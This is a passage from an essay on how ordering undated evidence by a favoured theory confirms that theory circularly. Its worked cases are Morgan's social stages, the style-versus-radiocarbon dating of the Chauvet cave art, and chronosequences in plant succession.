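# Ordering evidence by a favoured theory when no independent timeline exists, and how to avoid it

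## How a theory that sets the order comes to confirm itself

A sequence of dated events can test a theory about how something changes. But archaeologists, ecologists, biologists and, more recently, people who study AI systems often have objects, places, cells or test results that arose at different times, with no record of which came first. They commonly arrange this evidence by whichever theory of change seems most plausible, putting what looks early at the beginning. The finished series has to agree with the theory, because the theory set its order, but this is easy to forget. To avoid the problem, researchers need an independent timeline, meaning a sequence or set of dates obtained without using the theory they want to test.

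The nineteenth-century study of human societies is a good example of the problem because the man who did the sorting wrote down his rules.

### Morgan's stages and Boas's objection

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan divided human history into seven stages: three of what he called "savagery", three of what he called "barbarism", and then civilization. In his scheme, each stage after the first began with an invention, and he assigned peoples to the stages. The second stage began with fishing and fire, and he placed Aboriginal Australians and most Polynesians there. The third began with the bow and arrow and contained the Athapascans of Hudson's Bay, and the fourth began with pottery and contained the Iroquois. The fifth began with domestic animals in the Old World and with irrigated crops and adobe building in the Americas, and he placed the village-dwelling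 peoples of New Mexico there. The sixth began with iron and contained the Greeks of Homer's time, and civilization began with the phonetic alphabet. He assigned no people to the first stage because nobody had ever observed one in it.

Many of these peoples were alive at the same time, and the Iroquois did not descend from Australians. Morgan knew this, but wrote that for his purpose "the condition of each is the material fact, the time being immaterial." Yet he read the stages as a history, in which the remote ancestors of Europeans had lived first like the Australians and Polynesians, later like the Iroquois, and later still like the villagers of New Mexico. After grouping peoples by stage, he remarked on how alike the institutions within a stage were on every continent, and he counted this likeness as evidence that human institutions had followed a "predetermined" course.

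Morgan had independent evidence for part of his sequence. He noted that ancient deposits had often yielded stone tools without any pottery, which is evidence that the tools came first, and written records describe the Greeks and Romans as they entered civilization. But this evidence covers only a few steps in a history of seven stages, and the rest of the order comes from sorting by the theory.

In *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology*, Franz Boas (1896) challenged the assumption that each custom developed in the same way everywhere. Anyone who compares similar customs around the world to recover one uniform history must assume this, and Boas held that no one could prove it. Navajo clans arose when independent groups joined together, while on the North Pacific coast he had found clans that arose when a group split. The results look the same, so two peoples with clans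 need not have reached the same stage of a single sequence. Similarly, geometric designs can begin as pictures that artists gradually simplified, as by-products of a technique, as symbols, or as plain geometry. People wear masks in one place to hide from the spirit of a disease and in another to commemorate the dead.

Boas criticised a whole school and did not name Morgan. Lyman and O'Brien (2001), in *The Direct Historical Approach, Analogical Reasoning, and Theory in Americanist Archaeology*, class Morgan's scheme as orthogenesis, the doctrine that change runs through a fixed series of stages. They contrast it with Darwinian descent with modification, where the direction of change depends on which variants arise and which are passed on. A society's stage works as a kind of date if orthogenesis is true, but otherwise reveals little about time. So Morgan could infer chronological order from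 the condition of societies only by assuming the sort of theory he was offering evidence for.

Boas instead wanted researchers to study one small region closely, work out how its customs had developed, and only then compare regions. He complained that he had not yet seen any extended attempt to test such a theory on developments whose histories were already known.

### The circle in steps

Morgan's case has a lot of ethnography in it, which makes the reasoning hard to see. Without the ethnography it goes like this:

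1. A researcher holds a set of items without dates.
2. The researcher adopts an ordering assumption, a claim for deciding which of two items came earlier. "Simple forms precede complex ones" is the classic.
3. The researcher sorts the items by that claim.
4. The sorted series shows a trend. Complexity rises from one end to the other.
5. Someone cites the trend as support for the view that things develop from simple to complex.

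The claim at step 5 is the assumption from step 2. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the two steps may be three hundred pages or twenty years apart, and the person who cites the trend may never have learned how someone else arrived at the order. The mistake comes at step 5. Step 3 does no harm by itself, since a museum, for example, has to put its pots on the shelves in some order.

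In Hawaiian, a person uses the same words for cousins as for brothers and sisters, and the same words for uncles and aunts as for parents. Morgan took step 2 when he called this system of kinship terms "the simplest, and therefore the oldest form" of its class. From it he deduced a first form of the human family, in which groups of brothers and sisters married one another, though no observer had ever recorded such a family. He then showed that the Hawaiian terms fitted it and treated the fit as conclusive.

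### Order, direction and spacing

"The sequence" can mean the order of the items (which ones are neighbours), its direction (which end of the line is earlier), or their spacing (how much time lies between them). A researcher may have good evidence for one of these and none for the others.

Morgan took the order, direction and spacing from his theory. He used inventions to set the order and simplicity to set the direction. For the spacing, he grouped the achievements of each period together to form "some conception of the relative duration of these periods", which amounts to measuring time by the amount of progress.

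The direction of a sequence is the easiest part to get wrong without noticing, because good evidence for the order can make the direction look secure too. Archaeologists often arrange objects so that similar ones stand next to each other, a procedure called seriation, but similarity alone doesn't show which end is older. In the case of Boas's geometric designs, one school held that realistic pictures came first and decayed into zigzags and crosses. An essay from the Penn Museum sets out the opposite view, that weaving technique produced the geometric patterns first and people read animals and plants into them much later. The same designs in the same order fit both views. Linguists who infer ancient languages from modern ones face the same problem. *Tense–aspect–mood marking, language-family size and the evolution of predication* notes that if some languages have a feature and others lack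 it, either state could in principle be the ancient one, and a researcher needs a valid reason for picking one.

An anchor is an item whose date or position researchers know from outside the series. One item known to be the oldest fixes the direction of the whole series. Two dated items also fix the average pace between them, but not the spacing of the items in between.

For kinship terms, the outside information now exists. In *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology*, Passmore and Jordan (2020) used language family trees covering 176 societies in the Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan families. The root of such a tree gives it a direction that doesn't depend on anyone's view about whether simple kinship systems are old. They placed each society's system at the tip of its branch and estimated which systems the ancestors had used. For Austronesian, the family that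 includes Hawaiian, the most probable system at the root was the type English has, which separates cousins from siblings, with a probability of 0.85. In this reconstruction, the Hawaiian type developed from other types. In Uto-Aztecan the Hawaiian type was the most likely ancestor, but at only 0.31, and in Bantu a different type led with 0.40. No single one-way sequence fitted all three families.

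This estimate has weaknesses. The data classify systems by their cousin terms, the method can only infer types that still exist somewhere, and an earlier study of Bantu with a different set of trees favoured the Hawaiian type. A defender of Morgan could also say that his first stage came long before any of these language families. But that defence would leave Morgan without his evidence, because he needed the living Hawaiian system to be a relic handed down without a break from the earliest form of family. It can't be one if it developed from another system within the history of the Austronesian languages.

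An independent sequence sometimes supports a theory of progress. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes how Currie and colleagues used the Austronesian tree to reconstruct political organisation in the Pacific. They found that complexity had generally risen in small steps, much as a theory of stages would predict, but had sometimes fallen in larger ones. Archaeological and linguistic evidence agreed with the reconstruction. Sorting the same societies by complexity would have correctly shown the general rise, but it could not have revealed any of the falls.

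### What a perfect trend is worth

A small example shows exactly how much evidential strength is lost when a theory is used to order the evidence and that order is then used to support the theory. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not favour either hypothesis.

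Suppose six items each have a different score. Under the theory, each later item scores higher than the one before, while under the rival hypothesis, scores are unrelated to time. The items can be arranged in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 different orders, all equally probable under the rival hypothesis.

Suppose researchers know all six positions from an independent timeline, and the scores rise without exception. This result is certain if the theory is true and has a 1 in 720 chance if the rival is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 720, which is very strong evidence for the theory from six objects.

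Now suppose they know only that two items come from the bottom layer of a dig, two from the middle and two from the top, but not the order within each layer. This is a partial order, meaning that the order is known for some pairs of items but not for others. The theory now requires only that the two lowest scores lie in the bottom layer, the next two in the middle and the two highest at the top. The two items in each layer can go in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 720 arrangements fit the theory. If the scores fit this pattern, the ratio is 720 / 8 = 90.

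Finally, suppose they know nothing about the items' dates and sort them by score because the theory predicts that scores rise over time. The sorted series would rise perfectly whether the theory or its rival were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. With six thousand items, the chart would look much more convincing, but the ratio would still be 1.

The same counting covers the cases in between.

| What researchers know independently of the scores | Arrangements that fit the theory | Likelihood ratio |
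|---|---|---|
| All six positions | 1 | 720 |
| The order, but not which end is earlier | 2 | 360 |
| Three successive pairs | 8 | 90 |
| An earlier three and a later three | 36 | 20 |
| Only which item is the oldest | 120 | 6 |
| Nothing, so they sort by score | 720 | 1 |

Even a crude split into an older half and a younger half gives a ratio of 20, so lacking a full chronology is a poor reason to fall back on the theory.

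The second row understates how much losing the direction can matter. The ratio falls by only a factor of two there because the rival theory in this example is that scores have no relation to time. If the rival theory is instead that scores fall steadily, a line without a direction has a ratio of exactly 1. The two schools arguing over geometric designs were in this position.

Real theories also allow for exceptions. If a noisier version of the theory would produce a perfect rise only half the time, the top row drops from 720 to 360, while the bottom row doesn't change.

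### Why a second trait may not help

A defender of the ordering can point to a second trait that played no part in the sorting. If that trait also rises along the series, it seems to give the order some support. Morgan argued this way when he ranked peoples by their inventions and then found that their forms of family and government followed the same order.

Agreement between two traits supports a chronology only if the traits would be unrelated apart from time, and traits are very often related for other reasons. Suppose that in every period larger settlements have both more kinds of pot and more elaborate houses, and that the two traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. A researcher sorts the settlements by pots and calls the result a chronology. How closely will the houses follow that order?

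The assigned order is the ranking by pots, so the agreement between houses and "time" is the rank correlation between houses and pots, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they have no tendency to match. For normally distributed traits with correlation *r*, the expected rank correlation in a long series is (6/π) × arcsin(*r*/2). With *r* = 0.6 this is about 0.58, or about 0.51 on average with only six items. The calculation doesn't use the settlements' real dates, so they could all date from the same year.

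A routine significance test will not reveal this problem. With a hundred items, a rank correlation of 0.58 is almost six standard errors above zero, so the p-value will be tiny. This is good evidence that pots and houses are associated, but it doesn't show that either changed over time. Zero is the wrong benchmark for that question, because the researcher should expect a correlation of 0.58 even if nothing changed.

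To find the right benchmark, researchers can measure the two traits on items known to be the same age. If the correlation among those items is already 0.6, finding that the second trait rises when items are ordered by the first adds nothing to the case for a trend over time. The living peoples Morgan compared were nearly a same-age set, so no correlation among them between pottery and marriage rules could show what came first.

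Traits can occur together across societies because of common descent or borrowing. Boas already had a rule that phenomena with a proven historical connection must not count as independent evidence. Passmore and Jordan's results give an idea of how much this rule matters. Anthropologists had proposed 18 theories tying kinship terms to marriage, descent or residence, and had supported them largely with simple cross-tabulations of societies. When the tests allowed for shared ancestry, 19 of the 57 supported the theory being tested. Two of the theories had support in two language families, and none had support in all three.

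Adding more traits, however many, does not solve the problem if all the traits share the same cause. The problem is worse when researchers test the same measurements they used to set the order, as can happen when biologists arrange cells by gene activity.

### Does any dating method escape theory?

A sceptic can object that every date depends on a theory. Radiocarbon dating assumes a law of radioactive decay. Reading layers of soil assumes that the lower layer formed first. The language trees assume a model of how vocabulary changes. Calling a timeline "independent" then seems to mean only that we trust the theories behind it.

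A timeline is independent of a particular claim if the assumption used to order it is neither that claim nor dependent on it. One way to check is to suppose the claim is false and ask whether any of the dates would change. If Morgan was wrong that simple kinship systems are old, his order has no basis, but the half-life of carbon-14, which radiocarbon dating relies on, stays the same.

In *Data in Time*, Wylie (2016) quotes the chemist Willard Libby's explanation that physicists' decay rates could anchor archaeological dating because they do not depend on the chemical compound that holds the radioactive atoms, or on temperature or pressure. They also do not depend on whether artists improve with time, so radiocarbon dates from the Chauvet cave could contradict a chronology based on style. The same dates could not test whether radiocarbon decays at a constant rate, because they are calculated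 by assuming that it does.

Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, has defended the general point for decades. In *On "Heavily Decomposing Red Herrings"*, she accepts that archaeologists need theory to turn a find into evidence, but argues that this evidence can still independently constrain their conclusions. Jeffares adds in *Testing Times* that the inference from a physical trace to a past event should rest on well-tested regularities, such as decay rates. The assumption that the simplest form is "therefore the oldest" was never a regularity of this kind.

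Even an independent dating method can come to depend on the theory through choices about how it is used. If a laboratory throws out samples as contaminated whenever the date looks wrong for the style, the remaining dates will agree with the style, however sound the physics is. Lines of evidence also need to be independent of each other, as well as of the theory. Suppose that two methods each misdate one sample in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same sample about once in a hundred samples. If both errors come from the same contaminated soil, this can happen once in ten, and the second method then adds nothing.

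### When theory and sequence may adjust each other

In practice, researchers usually go back and forth between theory and timeline rather than building the timeline first. A theory suggests an order, a new find contradicts that order, and the theory changes. This raises the question of whether all of that reasoning is circular.

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour gave the best-known argument that using a theory to interpret the evidence for it need not be circular. He called the method bootstrapping. Scientists may use parts of a theory to derive an instance of one of its hypotheses from raw observations, and that instance can then confirm the hypothesis. Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, points out how permissive this is, since the assumptions may include the very hypothesis under test. But Glymour ruled out derivations that would have yielded a favourable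 instance whatever the observations had been.

If we use "scores rise over time" to order the six items, every possible set of scores will produce an instance of that claim, so sorting by the theory completely fails Glymour's condition. Bootstrapping therefore rules out this circular reasoning, although it sounds as if it would allow it.

Philosophers have criticised the rest of the account. Glymour at first let evidence confirm a hypothesis relative to itself, which later writers called "macho-bootstrapping", according to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*. David Christensen then built cases that satisfied the definition but confirmed nothing sensible. Glymour responded in 1983 with an extra condition that excluded them, as Żytkow (1986) recounts. In *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, Christensen (1990) argued that this repair failed and that any similar one would too. The dispute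 matters little for the ordering problem, because the condition about results that would have come out favourable anyway does not depend on Glymour's definition and can be expressed as a likelihood ratio of 1.

Mutual adjustment is legitimate, then, when some possible observation would have counted against the theory and researchers count only the part of the result that could have done so. In the layered dig, the layers fix the order of three successive pairs and the scores agree, which gives a ratio of 90. A researcher may reasonably use the theory to guess the order within each layer, since a working chronology has to put the items somewhere. The published series will then show six scores in a perfect rise, but the ratio is still 90, not 720, because the researcher used the theory to order the items within each pair.

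Those three decisions are also predictions that new evidence could test. *Glymour at the PSA* (2016) accepts testing a conjecture this way even if it came from a search through old evidence, as long as success is not guaranteed when the conjecture is false. If someone later finds an independent way to order the items within each layer, the chance that all three guesses are right is one in eight under the rival hypothesis. If all three are right, the ratio rises from 90 to 720, but a single wrong guess would refute the strict theory.

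## Cave paintings dated by style, and the radiocarbon dates from Chauvet

Most Ice Age cave paintings have no layer of earth over them that could be used to date them, so for much of the twentieth century prehistorians dated them by style, assuming that artists became more skilful over time. In the 1990s, laboratories began to date the charcoal in the drawings. At Chauvet, a cave in the south of France, the charcoal was about 10,000 years older than experts had first judged the drawings to be.

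### Leroi-Gourhan's four styles

Archaeologists divide this part of the Ice Age in western Europe into four main periods, identified by stone and bone tools: the Aurignacian, Gravettian, Solutrean and Magdalenian. In 1965 the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan matched these periods with four styles of art. The ages below are rough, and "BP" means years before present, which by convention is 1950.

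| Style | Period | Age (radiocarbon years BP) | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Aurignacian and early Gravettian | 30,000–25,000 | Stiff, crude outlines, mostly on blocks of stone |
| II | Gravettian and early Solutrean | 25,000–19,000 | A strongly curved neck and back, with a few details to identify the animal |
| III | Later Solutrean and early Magdalenian | 19,000–15,000 | Full, lively bodies with small heads and short legs, as at Lascaux |
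| IV | Middle and late Magdalenian | 15,000–11,000 | Natural proportions and detailed modelling, as at Altamira and Niaux |

In *Twenty Thousand Years of Palaeolithic Cave Art in Southern France* (1999), Jean Clottes, who later led the research at Chauvet, describes the accepted view that art began crudely in the Aurignacian and slowly improved until it peaked at Lascaux. Leroi-Gourhan also thought that artists had become increasingly interested in showing movement.

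The scheme was partly tied to independent dates, because prehistorians compared cave art with carved and engraved objects, some of which lie in layers of known age. In a 1998 conference paper, the German archaeologist Christian Züchner insisted that the classical chronology rested on such finds and on paintings that overlie one another, not on a doctrine of progress. He relied especially on Parpalló, a Spanish cave with art from a long series of layers, where artists regularly depicted animals with depth only from the late Solutrean onwards.

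Few images on cave walls had been dated directly. In a chapter of *Hunters of the Golden Age* (1999), edited by Roebroeks, Mussi and colleagues, Clottes cites a 1995 survey that listed only 27 wall images whose pigment had been dated. Europe had more than 300 known sites with wall art, and a single cave could hold hundreds of images.

Researchers used style to fill gaps in the dating, and a cave dated this way could then serve as an example of its period's art. This happened with Pair-non-Pair, a French cave with engraved animals and both Aurignacian and Gravettian layers. The specialists Brigitte and Gilles Delluc acknowledged that researchers usually chose the Gravettian because of the engravings' style. Züchner used the cave as a Gravettian example in a comparison of styles, although he allowed that its engravings might be Aurignacian. Combier and Jouve (2012), in *Chauvet cave's art is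 not Aurignacian*, list Pair-non-Pair among the caves with pictures of the giant deer Megaloceros and treat all of these caves as Gravettian. They then count the giant deer at Chauvet as a sign that its art is Gravettian too. Some other caves on their list have radiocarbon dates, but Pair-non-Pair adds no further evidence because its Gravettian date depends on style.

### The first attribution and the first dates

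Three cave explorers found Chauvet in December 1994. It has about 425 painted or engraved figures, with mostly red images near the ancient entrance and mostly black ones further in. The black images include lions, rhinoceroses and horses, many shaded and shown in motion.

Clottes wrote an afterword to the discoverers' book in 1995, before any dates were available. As Combier and Jouve recount, he compared the clouds of red dots and the hand stencils with those at Pech-Merle, the giant deer with those at Cougnac, and the horses' manes and ball-shaped hooves with those at Lascaux. He concluded that an age between 21,000 and 17,000 BP "or even earlier" was plausible. Later accounts describe this first attribution as Solutrean, or roughly 22,000 to 18,000 BP. A permanent exhibition in the nearby town dated the cave even later, to the Magdalenian, and the error remained on display for several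 years.

These comparisons were reasonable, but they could be no more reliable than the dates of the caves used for comparison. Two of those caves, Pech-Merle and Cougnac, later yielded radiocarbon dates older than experts had presumed.

Then a laboratory dated charcoal from drawings of two rhinoceroses and a bison at Chauvet and got dates from about 30,000 to 32,400 BP. This placed the drawings in the Aurignacian, the period of Style I. Yet one artist had stopped a lion's outline at the edge of some horses so that the lion seemed to stand behind them, and another had drawn a row of rhinoceros horns shrinking into the distance. Clottes admits that researchers would probably have dismissed a single such date as an error. They took the result seriously because several dates agreed.

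### How charcoal gives a date

A living tree takes in carbon from the air, including a tiny proportion of radioactive carbon-14. It stops when it dies, and half of the remaining carbon-14 then decays about every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures how much is left and calculates an age from it. Charcoal with an age of 31,000 BP has about 2 per cent of its original carbon-14.

Radiocarbon years differ from calendar years because the proportion of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time. Laboratories convert one to the other with a calibration curve, built from materials that researchers can also date in other ways, such as tree rings. At Chauvet, 32,000 to 30,000 radiocarbon years BP corresponds to roughly 37,000 to 33,500 calendar years ago.

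Radiocarbon dating of a charcoal drawing gives the age of the wood, and somebody could have drawn with the charcoal much later. The method also can't date Chauvet's red paintings, so dating them requires other evidence.

### The chronology of 2016

Quiles, Valladas and colleagues (2016), in *A high-precision chronological model for the decorated Upper Paleolithic cave*, assembled more than 350 dates from Chauvet, 259 of them radiocarbon. They sampled 71 pieces of charcoal from across the cave floor, 23 drawings, 36 animal bones, and 15 charcoal marks on the walls, many of which people had made with torches.

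To remove contamination, the laboratories washed the charcoal in acid, then alkali, then acid again. For 22 samples from the walls, they also dated the material that the alkali had dissolved, known as the humic fraction. Contamination of a different age would often give the charcoal and the humic fraction different dates, but here they agreed. In a separate trial, 47 laboratories around the world dated charcoal from the cave and obtained an average of 31,765 BP.

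Quiles and colleagues then built a Bayesian model, which combines measured dates with stated assumptions to estimate when each period began and ended. They excluded the least precise results, leaving 220 dates, and modelled those from the floor charcoal, the walls and the bears separately. The floor charcoal gave two periods of human activity, from about 37,000 to 33,500 and from about 31,000 to 28,000 years ago. The wall samples gave similar periods with wider margins. Nearly all the dated drawings belong to the earlier period, while the charcoal marks and possibly two drawings belong to the later one.

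The researchers sorted the dates into two phases before modelling them, so the two periods were an input to the model rather than a finding. They had reasons that did not depend on radiocarbon or style: bear scratches separate successive images on some panels, torch marks lie over decorated surfaces, and the excavation pits contain several thin layers. The floor charcoal dates also fall into two groups before any modelling.

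Other methods test the chronology without relying on carbon. Two fires had scorched the cave walls, and thermoluminescence, which measures the energy minerals have stored since they were last heated, placed both in the earlier period. Researchers dated the rockfalls at the entrance by measuring chlorine-36, which cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. These measurements put the fall that partly closed the entrance at 29,400 years ago and the two that finally sealed it at 23,500 and 21,500 years ago, with uncertainties of 1,000 to 1,800 years. Uranium-series dating of a mineral deposit on the fallen rock showed that the collapse happened at least 11,500 years ago.

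The rockfalls that sealed the entrance are good evidence against late Magdalenian artists, provided that the cave had no other way in, but they don't show whether the artists were Aurignacian or Solutrean. The Solutrean dates in the first attribution are in radiocarbon years, and 22,000 to 18,000 BP corresponds to about 26,000 to 22,000 calendar years ago, so Solutrean artists could have entered before the last rockfall.

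### Could the charcoal be contaminated?

Combier and Jouve argue that old bone had contaminated the samples. Chauvet is full of bear bones, and the artists might have used burnt bone as pigment. The laboratory at Gif-sur-Yvette, which produced the first Chauvet dates, had also dated black dots in the Spanish cave of Candamo to 32,310 BP. A second laboratory dated the dots to about 15,000 to 16,000 BP. Combier and Jouve conclude that the Gif laboratory had failed to remove bone from the Candamo sample and had made the same mistake at Chauvet.

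They found further support in the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12, two stable forms of carbon. On the scale laboratories use, wood charcoal from cold and temperate regions usually falls between −26 and −28. Floor charcoal from Chauvet averaged −23.3, which is closer to their estimate for decayed bear bone. However, specialists identified some of the charcoal as pine, which weakens this evidence because conifers tend to have less negative values than broad-leaved trees.

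It would also take a very large amount of old carbon to make a drawing look this much older. Suppose a drawing is 17,000 radiocarbon years old, about the age usually given for Lascaux, and contamination makes it look 31,000. Bone aged 37,000 BP, the oldest that Combier and Jouve mention in the cave, would have to supply about 90 per cent of the carbon in the sample. Even material with no carbon-14 left, such as coal, would have to supply more than 80 per cent. Making old charcoal look young takes far less contamination, since about 10 per cent of modern carbon would make a 31,000-year-old sample look 17,000.

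Combier and Jouve accept this consequence for the floor charcoal. They argue that the washes dissolved nearly all the wood and left mostly bone residue, so both parts of each sample gave the age of bears. But the same thing would have to have happened to pieces from all over the cave, and their argument would not explain why thermoluminescence, which uses no carbon, dated the scorched walls to the same period. Contamination therefore probably does not explain the evidence that people were lighting fires in the cave more than 33,500 years ago.

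The case is less complete for the drawings. The 47 laboratories tested charcoal from the floor, while Gif-sur-Yvette did most of the dating on the walls. One horse drawing gave 20,790 BP for its charcoal but 29,670 BP for its humic fraction. In the online supplement to *An alternative chronology for the art of Chauvet cave* (2015), Pettitt and Bahn argue that such a mismatch indicates contamination and casts doubt on the dates of the other drawings. The agreement that Quiles and colleagues later reported for 16 drawings answers much of this objection, but dates for the same drawings from a second laboratory would answer it better.

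### Could later artists have used old charcoal?

Even if the radiocarbon dates are right, the drawings might be younger than the charcoal. Pettitt and Bahn suggest that Solutrean or Magdalenian visitors found old charcoal on the floor and drew with it. The published photographs show charcoal in such good condition that they think someone could draw with it today.

More radiocarbon dates on the drawings will not remove this objection, because they show when the wood burned rather than when people drew with it. Most of the dated floor charcoal comes from the earlier period, so an artist who picked up a piece at random in 20,000 BP would probably have produced a drawing with an Aurignacian date. Finding such dates on nearly all the drawings is therefore about as likely under either account, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Distinguishing the two accounts requires evidence of when people made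 the drawings.

One such piece of evidence is a torch mark at Chauvet. According to Clottes, it lies on a film of calcite that covers some earlier paintings. The mark dates to 26,120 BP, so the paintings underneath must be older than that unless the torch was made of wood that was already ancient when it burned. Combier and Jouve object that two publications place this sample in different chambers and that they cannot see the mark in an official photograph, which is a fair complaint about the records. Even if the mark is accepted as reported, it would rule out Solutrean and Magdalenian dates only for the paintings beneath it, and those paintings could still be early Gravettian.

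Bear scratches could raise the images' minimum age further. Quiles and colleagues found no bear remains younger than 33,000 calendar years, so an image beneath a bear scratch should be at least that old. Combier and Jouve also dispute this, citing three younger bear bones from an earlier study and Spanish researchers who saw scratches over the red paintings but none over the black ones.

The lack of traces from later visitors also counts against reuse. Despite extensive sampling, Quiles and colleagues identified no charcoal, drawing or torch mark from after about 28,000 years ago. Later artists would have needed light to make dozens of large drawings deep underground. Combier and Jouve reply that oil lamps, such as those at Lascaux, leave few traces, and they cite one floor sample from Chauvet dated to 21,622 BP. But they also report that Solutrean visitors to another cave in the Ardèche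 burned pine branches that left clear marks. The early date is still more probable, though the evidence is stronger for the fires than for the individual drawings.

### Circular arguments on both sides

Pettitt and Bahn doubt the radiocarbon dates and propose different dates in *An alternative chronology for the art of Chauvet cave*, using stylistic comparisons, animal remains and which images lie on top of others. The paper's supplement assigns all the art to the Gravettian, Solutrean and Magdalenian. Combier and Jouve reach a similar result, and add that archaeologists have found almost no Aurignacian settlement in the Ardèche.

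The stylistic part of this case assumes that the known works are a fair sample of each period. Züchner, for instance, wrote that "the reindeer is a theme of magdalenian art. It is not represented earlier." Chauvet has about a dozen reindeer. If their presence counts as proof that the cave is not Aurignacian, no discovery of early reindeer could correct the rule. Clottes replied, in his chapter for Roebroeks and colleagues, that a few hundred surviving sites from more than 20,000 years are a poor basis for such confidence.

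Züchner in turn accused supporters of the early dates of circular reasoning. They had argued that lions, bears, rhinoceroses and other dangerous animals were typical of Aurignacian art, and that Chauvet's animals therefore fitted its dates, but Chauvet was itself a large part of the evidence that such animals were typical. Clottes did have evidence from other sites. Dangerous animals are about three times as common at dated Aurignacian sites in the Dordogne as at Gravettian ones, and they predominate among ivory figurines from Aurignacian layers in Germany. Züchner answered that the figurines are few and include a horse, a bison and a human.

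His criticism of the argument is sound, but the early dates could still be right, because the measurements on charcoal and scorched rock don't depend on the dangerous animals. If the critics gave up style as evidence, they could still doubt the samples and suspect that old charcoal had been reused, but they would have little evidence for the Solutrean or Magdalenian in particular.

Style can also predict dates well when researchers compare specific motifs instead of ranking works by skill. Hand stencils with bent thumbs appear at both Pech-Merle and Gargas, where a bone wedged in the wall near the hands was dated to about 26,900 BP. Without assuming that the stencils were crude or advanced, Clottes and his colleagues inferred from this similarity that some of the Pech-Merle art was Gravettian. A horse there, associated with hand stencils, was later dated to 24,640 BP, which supports their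 inference.

### How a clock's errors differ from a theory's

If artists did not steadily improve, anyone who dates drawings by skill will place skilful early ones too late and clumsy late ones too early. A second expert who uses the same scheme will make the same mistakes.

Errors in radiocarbon dating depend on the carbon in a sample, so they can affect a row of dots as easily as a skilled drawing of a horse. At Candamo, at least one of the two laboratories was wrong by many thousands of years, and researchers found out because the results disagreed. Such errors can stay hidden if researchers publish or keep only the dates they expected. Combier and Jouve quote members of the Chauvet team who wrote that they could draw conclusions about one mammoth drawing only if its date matched their expectations. By 2012, that date had still not been published.

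Repeated measurements have not settled every case. Züchner pointed to two similar bison in Cosquer cave with dates about 8,000 years apart, a gap he thought impossible for such similar pictures. *Redefining shared symbolic networks during the Gravettian in Western Europe* (2020) reports that laboratories have now dated each bison three times, with consistent results for each animal. This makes a random error unlikely, but a contaminant could still have affected every sample from the same picture. The paper calls the Cosquer dates hard to interpret and suggests that repainting might explain why one horse gave both older and younger results.

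Later research at Chauvet has used the early chronology as a working assumption. *Dating the landscape evolution around the Chauvet-Pont d'Arc cave* (2021) takes 37,000 years ago as the date of the first known human presence, but dates the natural arch outside and does not retest the drawings.

If Chauvet is early, Aurignacian art cannot have been crude everywhere, though art may still have improved gradually at some stage. Clottes accepted that a long development might have come earlier, but he preferred to think of a zigzag, with high points and declines in different places. Combier and Jouve reasonably object that nobody had charted these declines.

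Newer finds from Indonesia also move the beginning of cave painting back. On the island of Sulawesi, Brumm and colleagues reported in 2021 that a painting of a pig was at least 45,500 years old, and Oktaviana and colleagues reported in 2024 that a scene with a pig and human-like figures was at least 51,200 years old. Both teams used uranium-series dating on mineral crusts that had formed over the paint, which gives a minimum age for the picture. Dating calcite over one of Chauvet's black drawings in the same way could settle the question of reused charcoal. If the crust were 30,000 years old, the drawing would be at least that old, whenever the wood had burned.

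## Plant succession read from sites of different ages

Unlike the experts who first judged the drawings at Chauvet, ecologists often have dates for the places they study. They can still be wrong about how one place changed, because the dates only show how old several different places are.

In succession, some plants gradually replace others on ground that is new or that a disturbance has cleared. For example, weeds cover an abandoned field, and shrubs and trees later replace them. This can take centuries, so ecologists have long visited places of different ages and treated them as successive stages of one place's history. They call this method space-for-time substitution and a series of such places a chronosequence.

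The method assumes that the sites differ only in age and that they have all had the same history, including the same climate, disturbances and supply of seeds. Both assumptions must hold for each site to have already passed through the condition of every younger one. Johnson and Miyanishi (2008) set out these assumptions in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession* and reviewed how well they had held up. They found 249 references to chronosequences and succession from 2000 to 2007 and reported that most had not tested the assumptions.

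Researchers can go wrong by inferring a site's age from its vegetation. If they call one site "early" because it has pondweed and another "late" because it has trees, they are using the theory to order the sites, as Morgan did. Dating the ground prevents that mistake, but researchers can still be wrong to assume that the sites share a history. If one hillside lost its ice 200 years ago and another lost it 60 years ago, the older one may not have looked, 60 years after losing its ice, the way the younger one looks today.

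Researchers still order some sites by their vegetation and others by known ages. *Mechanisms underlying the effects of alpine wetland vegetation succession* classed ten sites around Qinghai Lake in China as early, transitional, middle or mature by their plant communities, but acknowledged that this gave only a potential sequence. *Active restoration efforts drive community succession and assembly in a desert* compared plots using the known time since people had stabilised the sand on each. It justified comparing plots of different ages, instead of following the same plots over time, by their shared climate and similar starting conditions. Johnson and Miyanishi regard these similarities as necessary but not sufficient, because such plots can still have different histories.

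### The dunes of Lake Michigan

In 1899, the American botanist Henry Chandler Cowles described the plants at the southern end of Lake Michigan. The lake had shrunk since the Ice Age and left rows of dunes behind, with the oldest furthest inland. Textbooks show dune grasses near the beach, then cottonwoods, pines and oaks, and present this as the order in which plants occupy a single dune. Cowles expected beech and maple to eventually replace the oaks. He thought each group of plants improved the soil and changed the light until the next group could grow there, a process ecologists call facilitation.

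In *Dune Floras of Lake Michigan*, Cowles explained that dunes attracted him because moving sand buries traces of the past and leaves plants "subject almost entirely to existing physical conditions." If so, differences in the dunes' histories would hardly matter.

The textbook diagram implies that grass once covered the cottonwood ridge. But cottonwood seedlings establish only on moist sand close to the water table, and they do not colonise dunes already covered in marram grass. They start in hollows, often on the beach, and survive being buried by sand because they grow quickly and put out new roots. The ridge therefore formed around the trees and probably never had a grass stage. Cowles himself had reported that cottonwoods germinate in hollows on the upper beach.

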